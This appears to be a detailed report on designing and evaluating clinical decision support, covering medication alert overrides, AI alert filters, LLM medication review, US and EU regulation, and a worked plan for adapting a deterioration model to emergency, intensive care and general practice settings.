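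An alert can also be accurate but give the doctor little information about her patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The patients' histories may explain much of the gap, because clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and only 4% when the patient had not. If a patient has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble, the doctor has evidence that the gene test doesn't provide, though a higher dose may still be unsafe.

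Two invented hospitals show why the override rate alone says little about safety. Each has 1,000 alerts a month.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that should change the order | 60 | 200 |
| Of these, accepted | 55 | 70 |
| Of these, overridden without justification | 5 | 130 |
| Alerts that should not change the order | 940 | 800 |
| Of these, accepted needlessly | 25 | 10 |
| Of these, overridden with justification | 915 | 790 |
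| Override rate | 92% | 92% |

Doctors at Hospital A miss 8% of the useful alerts, and doctors at Hospital B miss 65%. A pharmacist reviewing 100 random overrides would expect to find about 14 unjustified ones at Hospital B and perhaps one at Hospital A, so even a small audit could distinguish the two hospitals. The audit should also include some accepted alerts, since needless changes to prescriptions can harm patients too.

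### Three levels of alert in Shanghai

Hospitals can reserve the most disruptive alerts for the most dangerous orders, as an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai does. In one year, its rule-based software flagged 123,914 prescriptions, about 5% of the total, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

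| Level | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the order or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the order | 3,427 | 97% |

Reclassifying a reminder as a warning would not necessarily make doctors act on it, because the alert levels covered different problems. Most dosing problems triggered warnings, which a doctor can resolve by changing a number. Tang and colleagues also had no independent standard for which orders were wrong, so they could count the orders stopped but not the errors prevented.

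When a doctor gave a reason for keeping an order after a warning, an online pharmacist could review the order. Pharmacists decided on 1,089 orders and approved 868 (80%), which suggests that most of these overrides were reasonable. But the system let an order through if the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, and another 295 orders went through this way.

One dangerous gap in the checking software's rules produced almost no alerts. The order form's default for the nasal steroid mometasone was two sprays per nostril, the adult dose. The software treated this as two sprays in total, the correct dose for a child aged 3 to 11, so doctors could prescribe twice that dose for a child without a warning. After pharmacists corrected the rule, alerts about mometasone doses rose from 2–4 a month to 3,022 in May. A default of one spray per nostril for children could have prevented most of these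 errors without an alert.

Graafsma and colleagues cite a randomised trial that offers stronger evidence for fitting alerts to a specialty. Intensive care units turned on only the interaction alerts relevant there, and the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12%. An alert about an interaction that requires extra blood tests may be useful in a family practice but not in a unit that already tests blood several times a day.

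### What machine-learning filters miss

Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI for medication alerts in hospitals. Five reported that the AI reduced alerts, by between 14% and 90%. Only two of the ten systems were in use, and no study had tested its system at an outside hospital.

Some filters missed many errors. A system for children's prescriptions in Korea cut alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month but caught only 81% of prescribing errors. A French system missed 26% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention, though the existing rules missed 31%. None of the French system's misses was life-threatening, but the test covered only 3,364 orders, so the true rate of life-threatening misses could be as high as one in about 1,100 orders.

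Another model, trained on 3.5 million alerts, could hide 54% of them while keeping at least 99% of those that users would have acted on. But its standard for which alerts to keep is users' past behaviour, so at Hospital B a model trained this way would learn to hide the 130 useful alerts that doctors wrongly dismiss.

The Israeli system mentioned earlier ran beside MedAware, a commercial program that looks for unusual prescriptions. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* credits MedAware with over eight times as many prescribing changes as the older rules. This is true per alert but not overall. The percentages that Graafsma and colleagues report imply these numbers for every 1,000 prescriptions:

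| | Alerts | Clinically relevant alerts | Alerts that changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older rules | 371 | 59 | 20 |
| MedAware | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware would have far fewer interruptions but could lose most of the useful changes to prescriptions. MedAware makes more sense as an addition to the rules. About 60% of its alerts came after the doctor had prescribed, when a change in the patient's record made a drug risky.

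Filtering increases the number of useful alerts that doctors act on only when:

share of useful alerts kept × new acceptance rate > old acceptance rate

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of useful alerts. To act on more useful alerts than they do now, doctors at Hospital B would have to accept more than 39% of those that remain, up from 35%. At Hospital A, only 54 useful alerts would remain, so doctors could not match the 55 they act on now even if they accepted every one. The filter might still be worth having for the time it saves, as long as the alerts it hides are not about serious dangers.

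Clinicians may be more likely to accept alerts when they get fewer of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses with fewer than 10. But busier shifts could explain both the alerts and the overrides.

### Choosing an antidepressant

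Alerts work best when an order is clearly wrong. Choosing among several suitable drugs is harder to support, and feedback on the choice is slow. For example, it may take 4 to 12 weeks to learn whether an antidepressant works, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*.

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested AI advice on this choice with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each saw 17 short descriptions of invented patients, 12 of them with a simulated AI recommendation. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice, and these ratings determined the clinicians' scores.

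| Advice | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Right | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Wrong, with a list of the patient features behind it | 0.262 |

The AI was right two-thirds of the time, and clinicians scored almost the same with its advice (0.356) as without it (0.357). The break-even accuracy was (0.357 − 0.299) / (0.384 − 0.299), or about 68%, just above the AI's accuracy. Even an AI that was always right would have raised their average score by less than 0.03.

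The feature list may have made wrong advice more persuasive, but the evidence is weak. The score was significantly lower with the list than with no advice, but the experiment did not establish that it was lower than with unexplained wrong advice (0.298). However, Jackson and colleagues report that explanations in other studies led clinicians to trust wrong recommendations too much.

Some participants may also not have answered carefully. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them online over two days and paid them with a $20 gift card. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, although most of the recommendations were the drugs experts preferred.

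A list of options suits such choices better than a single answer. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* describes a study of 366 bloodstream infections in which physicians' choices matched one of the AI's listed treatments in 96.1% of cases but its top recommendation in only 74.6%. A longer list is easier to match, but in about one in five cases the physician chose a listed treatment other than the top one. Showing only the top recommendation would have made the AI appear to disagree with those choices, even though its full list included them as acceptable options.

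### Switching from intravenous to oral antibiotics

Doctors also have to reconsider drugs that patients are already taking. In England, 19% of patients on intravenous antibiotics stay on them despite meeting the criteria for tablets, according to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*. Switching earlier can shorten hospital stays and prevent infections from the drip.

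*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) tested whether AI changes clinicians' decisions about switching patients from intravenous to oral antimicrobials. Forty-two clinicians from 23 UK hospitals each read short case summaries of 12 patients and decided whether each patient could switch. For some cases, they had the usual patient data and the national decision aid, a guideline they applied themselves (Harvey, Hand and colleagues, 2023, *Development of National Antimicrobial Intravenous-to-Oral Switch Criteria and Decision Aid*). For the others, they also saw recommendations from an AI model and from software that applied the guideline. Because clinicians saw both recommendations for the same cases, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the AI.

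Clinicians mostly made similar decisions with and without the recommendations, and took a similar amount of time. Where decisions differed significantly, the recommendations made clinicians less likely to switch the patient from the drip to tablets (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). In the clearest case, both systems advised against switching. Most clinicians who saw this advice kept the patient on the drip, while most who didn't see it chose tablets.

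Clinicians opened the AI's explanations in only 9% of the cases where they could. They were often able to ignore wrong advice. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), an account from the network behind the study, concludes that this challenges concerns about over-reliance. That conclusion is too strong, because a third of the participants were infectious disease specialists, many joined through personal contacts or a professional association, and only about 20 people saw each version of each case. A junior doctor on a night shift might follow the wrong advice that these participants ignored.

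Doctors are already cautious about switching patients from intravenous to oral treatment, and advice to wait fits that caution. A tool that advises both switching and waiting could therefore prolong intravenous treatment, which is a problem if a hospital wants patients to switch sooner. Hospitals should measure how many suitable patients switch, as well as how many doctors use the tool.

### Stopping a drug nobody needs

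Deprescribing means stopping a drug under supervision because its likely harm outweighs its benefit. No new order triggers a check of the man's acid suppressant, and each doctor may assume a colleague had a reason to continue it.

*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 626 drugs taken by 92 older emergency patients. The model first looked for published criteria that might apply to each drug, then read the patient's record to decide whether to recommend stopping it. The first step had a positive predictive value of 83%, but only 47% of the model's recommendations to stop a drug were correct. It once advised stopping warfarin because a test showed slow clotting, which is warfarin's intended effect.

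Over half the errors came from complicated conditions in the criteria, and 39% from unclear circumstances such as missing information. The model's confidence also poorly predicted whether it was right. The model would therefore be more useful for listing drugs to review than for recommending which ones to stop.

### AI alone, pharmacist alone and both together

Pharmacists can use an LLM to check a patient's whole drug list for problems. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, using 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. Six pharmacists reviewed some cases alone and others with output from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer LLMs have since surpassed.

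| Reviewer | All errors found | Errors capable of serious harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | About 44% |
| LLM alone | 51% | 52% |
| Both together | 61% | 66% |

The combination looks best, but the overall differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with the LLM (43%) than without it (52%). Ong and colleagues suggest that the model's general training did not match local dosing guidelines. Giving it the hospital's own drug information did not help, so a hospital would do better to use a calculator with written rules for doses.

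The pharmacists had 90 minutes for seven or eight cases, or about 12 minutes per patient. Only about a third of the problems the LLM flagged were real, so a prescriber with half a minute could not have separated them from the false ones.

### Three interfaces for one patient

The interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin needs an interruptive alert, because the doctor has no reason to look for it. The alert should appear when she selects clarithromycin, before she fills in the rest of the order. It should state the danger in one line and offer two buttons, one to pause simvastatin until the course ends and one to choose another antibiotic. The hospital should block an order only if its own audits show that doctors are almost never justified in overriding that alert. Even then, the doctor needs a quick way past the block in an emergency.

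To choose an antibiotic, the doctor needs a passive list she can open before deciding. It should show a few suitable drugs and how they differ for this patient, such as the dose adjusted for his kidney function and whether he could take them as tablets. The software should first check its suggestions against the safety rules. In the antidepressant experiment, one wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure, and a simple rule could have removed it.

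The acid suppressant needs a review at a fixed point, such as when the man leaves intensive care or goes home. The screen should show who started the drug, why, whether that reason still holds and how to stop it safely. Better still, the intensive care staff could enter a stopping point when they order the drug, since the review would then need no AI.

### When the pharmacist should receive the message

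The system should send a finding to the pharmacist first when checking it takes minutes, involves several drugs or prescribers, and can wait. This applies to deprescribing suggestions, most LLM findings and a daily list of patients who may be ready to switch to tablets. The pharmacist can discard the incorrect findings and send the doctor one message with a proposed change. The doctor should still directly receive warnings she can resolve immediately and questions that depend on the goal of treatment.

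Pharmacists' time is limited too. One model in the review by Graafsma and colleagues caught 99% of the orders that needed a pharmacist's intervention, but only 9% of its warnings were correct. Based on its reported figures, pharmacists would have to read about 65% of all orders. A hospital could start by using such a model only for high-risk drugs and patients with failing kidneys, then expand its use only if the pharmacists can keep up.

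The software also has to fit the order in which people work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify patients' home medicines that misfired when doctors opened the form before pharmacists had finished their part. The software should not treat a dangerous order as approved because a pharmacist hasn't responded, as could happen after 30 seconds in Shanghai. If no pharmacist is on duty at night, the question about the acid suppressant can wait until morning, but the simvastatin warning has to go straight to the doctor.

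## Fitting general frameworks to a specialty

A hospital that buys decision support for several departments has to follow laws and evaluation guidelines written for all of them. These rarely specify who should receive a piece of advice, when it should appear or how hard it should be to dismiss.

### The FDA's four criteria

Under US law, decision support software escapes regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in its 2026 guidance:

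1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a stream of readings from a monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis of its advice independently, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

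Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes two important changes to the FDA's guidance since the 2022 version. Software used to have to offer more than one recommendation to avoid device rules. The FDA now does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Some risk scores also qualify, but a program that predicts heart attacks and strokes does not if its predictions cover the next 24 hours.

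The table applies the criteria to two versions of a hypothetical model that warns of a patient's deterioration. The hospital version analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and sends an alert. The general practice version uses one set of measurements from a visit and displays the patient's risk.

| Criterion | Hospital version | General practice version |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Fails: hourly readings form a pattern | Probably passes |
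| Medical information | Fails for the same reason | Probably passes |
| Supports judgement | Fails: the alert is a specific output | Depends on how far it directs the doctor |
| Independent review | Fails: the decision is urgent | Fails if the doctor must act at once |

The hospital version closely matches one of the FDA's examples of a device. The general practice version is harder to classify, and a longer forecast might not be enough to exempt it. According to the FDA, a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate is also a device.

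Cooley objects that the only source the FDA cites on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics article, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. Later experiments partly support the agency, but they suggest that time pressure increases reliance on advice mainly when the advice comes before the user's own answer, a distinction the guidance does not make.

The guidance also leaves most design choices open. For example, a sepsis alert counts as a device whether it goes to a nurse or a pharmacist, and whether it appears once or every 15 minutes.

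### Transparency and human oversight

ONC (2024) revised its certification criteria for decision support in its HTI-1 rule. The rule required developers of certified health software to supply detailed information about any predictive tools that came with it, in what ONC calls an "AI model card" (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking*, 2026). The aim was to let clinicians judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

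ONC has now dropped this requirement. Its HTI-5 rule, published in October 2026, removes the model cards and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and some provisions follow on January 1. ONC argued that its cuts would reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion unchanged.

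Developers may still have duties under FDA rules, nondiscrimination law and their contracts with customers, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes. A hospital that wants the information on a model card should therefore require it in the contract. It should also ask for results from the department that will use the tool, because a model that is accurate on average can still perform poorly in one department.

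Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The safeguards must suit the risks and the context of use, so designs can differ between departments, but the article does not specify how. Awareness of automation bias may achieve little by itself, since planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a course on AI.

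These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including triage of emergency patients, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Guidelines for evaluation

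DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI decision support in live care, is more useful for planning a pilot. Its items cover the intended users and patients, how the system fits into care, what errors occurred, and how often and why users departed from the advice. A hospital can use these items as a checklist, but they don't specify how many errors are acceptable or which design to try first.

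The SEIPS model (Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety) treats people, tasks, tools, physical surroundings and the organisation as parts of one work system. A hospital using it might discover that an alert fails because it arrives during the nurses' handover, or because the screen can't be seen from the bedside. The model helps staff find such problems but doesn't help them decide which matters most.

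Task–technology fit is a narrower framework that describes how well a tool helps a particular person do a particular set of tasks. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues, 2025) used it to analyse 21 studies of clinicians' experience with AI. Clinicians in several studies found exact percentages hard to use for individual patients. An emergency physician said that most colleagues ignored a sepsis score because it had not helped with "what we do next". In another study, three colour-coded or otherwise visual risk levels replaced the percentages soon after launch.

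Clinicians responded better to systems that recommended a specific action, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test. However, only eight of the studies examined systems in clinical use, and a tool that clinicians like can still mislead them. In the model, the goal is better performance, not greater use.

*Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which 70 studies of decision support applied 50 different theories, models or frameworks, 40 of them only once. With so little overlap, the studies' findings are hard to compare.

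### Is specialty the right unit?

None of these frameworks divides decision support by medical specialty, but hospitals often buy and supervise software by department. This makes sense because doctors in one specialty share training, guidelines and routines, and work with similar data. *The EM Physician's AI Stack* (He, 2026) tells emergency physicians to ask for evidence from emergency medicine, even if a developer has tested its model on millions of patients. Some trial evidence, from the intensive care units that kept only the drug interaction alerts relevant to them, also supports fitting software to a department.

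Work also varies within a specialty. A pathologist searching for tumour needs different help from one grading it. Needs can also differ between laboratories. Peek and colleagues cite a review that advised designers to focus on reducing workload rather than increasing accuracy in specialist pathology centres. Some needs, however, are shared across specialties. An intensive care doctor ordering an antibiotic has much the same need for an interaction check as a doctor on any other ward.

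*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison across specialties, combined 50 studies from 17 specialties. Accuracy varied greatly, and almost none of the variation was due to chance. But the analysis did not separate differences between specialties from differences within them, so it cannot show how much of the variation is due to specialty.

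The individual results suggest that specialty is a poor guide to accuracy. In infectious diseases, 13 studies reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.91. Twelve of them dealt with antibiotic resistance, so the general task was not a much better guide. Differences in patients, data and methods could all have contributed to the range.

The paper's average AUC of 0.652 is probably too low. The average includes 58 values, 13 of which come from two studies that also list a much higher AUC for the same models. For one model that predicts bleeding, the two figures are 0.14 and 0.82. The lower figures are probably areas under the precision–recall curve, a different measure that tends to be low when the outcome is rare. Without the 13 lower values, the simple average is 0.79.

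The paper also contradicts itself about clinical use. One passage gives adoption rates from six studies and override rates from four, but according to another, no study documented adoption and only one reported overrides. The paper therefore can't be used to judge how clinicians in any specialty respond to AI advice.

A hospital pilot in Brussels shows that one tool can attract users in many specialties (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*). The pilot gave 28 physicians in nine specialties an on-demand LLM assistant inside the patient record. Over one month, 64% of them used it daily, and summaries, information retrieval and drafting notes made up over 70% of its use. The hospital then offered it to everyone, and 1,028 users started 14,910 conversations in five months, about three per user each month.

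Most doctors need to find and summarise information, which may be why a common interface worked. But Griot and colleagues chose not to measure patient outcomes or time saved. Neither they nor Waldock and colleagues tested whether a design fitted to one specialty leads to better decisions than a shared one.

The task, the user and the moment of the decision are a better starting point for design than the specialty, because they determine what a clinician can do with advice. The specialty is still useful for choosing guidelines, test cases and the people responsible for the system. Researchers could test this view by giving doctors from several specialties the same tasks with the same right and wrong advice. If doctors with equal skill at the task and equal time still responded differently by specialty, specialty would deserve more weight.

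### A procedure for adapting a system

A hospital can adapt a system in eight steps:

1. Describe the decision and how long the user has to make it.
2. List the data that will be missing or out of date at that moment.
3. Identify the user, including the least experienced person likely to be on duty.
4. Estimate the harm from a needless warning and from a missed one.
5. Choose the recipient, moment, form and strength of the advice.
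6. Test the design in simulation, with some deliberately wrong advice.
7. Run the model silently on real patients.
8. Introduce it, then monitor its use, overrides and missed cases.

Suppose a hospital group wants to use one deterioration model in an emergency department, an intensive care unit and a general practice. The model uses age, vital signs and blood tests to estimate the chance that a patient will die or need new organ support, such as a ventilator, within 24 hours. The figures in this example are invented.

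The definition of deterioration matters in the first step. A model that predicted transfer to intensive care would be useless in the intensive care unit, where every patient has already arrived. Even with a suitable definition, the decisions differ between specialties. Emergency staff have minutes to decide who needs a doctor first, and later decide whether a patient can go home. Intensive care staff decide whether to reassess a patient or change treatment. A general practitioner has one short visit to choose between hospital, a return visit and treatment at home.

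Missing data may rule out using the same model everywhere. Blood results are often pending in the emergency department. In intensive care they are plentiful, but the model lacks the patient's drug doses. The general practitioner has no same-day blood results, and if the software fills the gaps with normal values, a sick patient will look healthier than he is. General practice needs a version that uses only age and vital signs, or a simple written score.

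Users also differ in how easily they can get help. An intensive care nurse can ask a colleague at the next bed to look at the patient, while a general practitioner may be alone.

For the fourth step, let H be the harm from a needless warning and B the harm that a useful warning prevents. A warning is worth giving when:

risk × B > (1 − risk) × H

so the risk that should trigger it is:

threshold = H / (H + B)

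In the emergency department, a needless warning might do 1 unit of harm by delaying other patients, and a useful one might prevent 19, so the threshold for warning is a 5% risk. Intensive care staff already watch their patients closely, so a useful warning might prevent only 4 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 20%. In general practice, a needless trip to hospital might do 4 units of harm and a useful warning might prevent 36, so the threshold is 10%. These thresholds work only if the model's risk estimates are accurate in each setting and a warning leads to the right action.

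The table shows the designs that follow, and what supports each choice.

| Choice | Emergency department | Intensive care unit | General practice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Triage nurse, then the treating doctor | Bedside nurse, who can forward it to the doctor | The doctor or nurse seeing the patient | Inference: who can check and act first |
| Moment | When the nurse records urgency, and again at a discharge order | When the risk rises sharply | After someone enters vital signs and before the doctor explains the plan | Partly a trial: the MARS-ED score changed almost nothing after doctors had made a plan. The exact moments are inference |
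| Form | One action and two reasons | The values that changed, above the drug doses | A request to repeat an abnormal reading, then a choice between referral and an early return visit | Comparison of emergency studies for single actions; inference elsewhere |
| Strength | Interrupts if the patient may need more urgent care or is about to go home | Nurse must answer a new sharp rise; the trend stays passive | Interrupts only if a dangerous reading has no matching action | General practice: trials of similar pop-ups found better-rated records but no clear benefit to patients. Elsewhere: inference |
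| Threshold | 5% | 20% | 10% | Invented estimates of harm |

No trial has tested these three designs as a set. The evidence is strongest for what to avoid, such as a bare risk score that appears after the doctor has decided what to do.

### Testing before and after launch

The simulation should use errors that are plausible in each setting. Emergency doctors might see a low risk estimate for a man whose aorta is leaking but whose blood pressure is still normal. Intensive care nurses might see a falling risk estimate for a patient whose blood pressure is normal only because his vasopressor dose has risen. A general practitioner might get a warning about a patient whose heart is racing because he has just climbed the stairs.

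Each group should also judge the same cases without the model, for comparison. If most users miss the vasopressor error, for example, the designers could show the dose beside the risk and repeat the test. The hospital should set the pass mark before the test, or it may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

In silent running, the model scores real patients but staff do not see the output. This reveals missing data, delays and the likely number of warnings without exposing patients to wrong advice. It also shows how the same threshold performs in different settings. Suppose 1 in 5 intensive care patients and 1 in 1,000 general practice patients deteriorate. With the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings, most warnings could be correct in intensive care while nearly all were false in general practice.

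Silent running takes longest where deterioration is rare. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, the hospital group needs about 250 patients who deteriorate. An emergency department with 100 patients a day would see that many in 50 days. An intensive care unit with four admissions a day would take about ten months. A practice with 100 visits a day would need about ten years, so it would have to pool its data with other practices. Twenty practices of that size could finish in about six months.

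Even then, some apparent false alarms will involve patients whom staff noticed and treated in time. This problem gets worse after launch, because a warning that prevents deterioration looks the same in the data as one that was never needed. Reviewers therefore have to read a sample of records instead of relying on the count of false alarms.

Monitoring should cover accepted warnings, overrides and patients who deteriorated without a warning. It should not depend on staff volunteering their opinions. In Brussels, feedback declined after the pilot even though many people were using the assistant. Departments should not introduce a tool unless someone will be responsible for it after launch. That person should have the authority to switch off the warnings if, for example, a new monitor starts sending false readings.

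### What doctors fear about liability

Recording overrides can change how doctors use a system. For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. The physicians already had to click through certain drug safety warnings in the patient record, and those clicks became part of the legal record. They did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would also be recorded there, which made them inclined to avoid it.

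The physicians also worried about giving feedback. One wanted to correct the tool but did not know what ticking a feedback box would mean in a lawsuit. Another said they would email the medical director instead, to avoid becoming responsible for catching the system's errors. If many doctors did this, the override log would miss some of the most useful criticism.

The physicians wanted four things alongside the recommendation: professional guidelines and published research, their own hospital's policy, material to help them explain the choice to patients, and the names of people they could consult. These could make advice easier to check and defend. All but one would have looked at the recommendation last, after making a provisional decision and checking the guidelines. That order suits choosing a drug on a ward, but a trauma team has no time for it.

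These interviews describe physicians' fears and do not show how courts decide. One participant had testified in a case where a doctor followed a colleague's advice that went against the guidelines and was liable for the patient's injury. The participant expected courts to treat AI advice the same way, but one case about human advice cannot establish that.

Before launch, a hospital's lawyers need to settle what the system records, who can see it and whether it might become evidence, and the hospital should tell staff. For the deterioration model, the system could automatically record that a warning appeared and let the nurse choose a brief reason such as "sensor slipped" or "doctor already present". Nurses should have a separate channel for reporting software faults, so that they can report a bad warning without appearing to take responsibility for it. The hospital should not promise that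 these reports will stay out of court unless the law protects them.

### The cost of local versions

Three designs are harder to maintain than one. If the developer updates the model twice a year, staff have to check it six times, once per update in each setting, and someone may forget to correct a fault in one of them. Nurses who move between departments could also misread a familiar symbol and do the wrong thing, for example if red means "see within ten minutes" in the emergency department but "repeat the measurement" in intensive care.

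A single design would still require most of the testing, because its accuracy and its effect on staff would need checking in all three settings. For example, version 2 of the Epic sepsis model needed a different threshold at each of the four health systems that tested it.

The hospital group can limit the extra work by sharing as much as possible. The emergency department and intensive care unit could use the same model, colours, log and test software, and differ only in the threshold, recipient, timing and message. The practice's version needs its own validation because it uses less data, but it can share the rest. Peek and colleagues recommend reusable technical infrastructure for this kind of deployment. Before changing the threshold or user of a cleared device, the hospital should ask the developer whether the clearance would still apply.

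Every local difference should have a written reason and an owner. If the intensive care unit wants a different message, its staff should first show in simulation that the shared message leads to mistakes. Each difference has to be tested again after every update, which is not worth doing for one department's colour preference.
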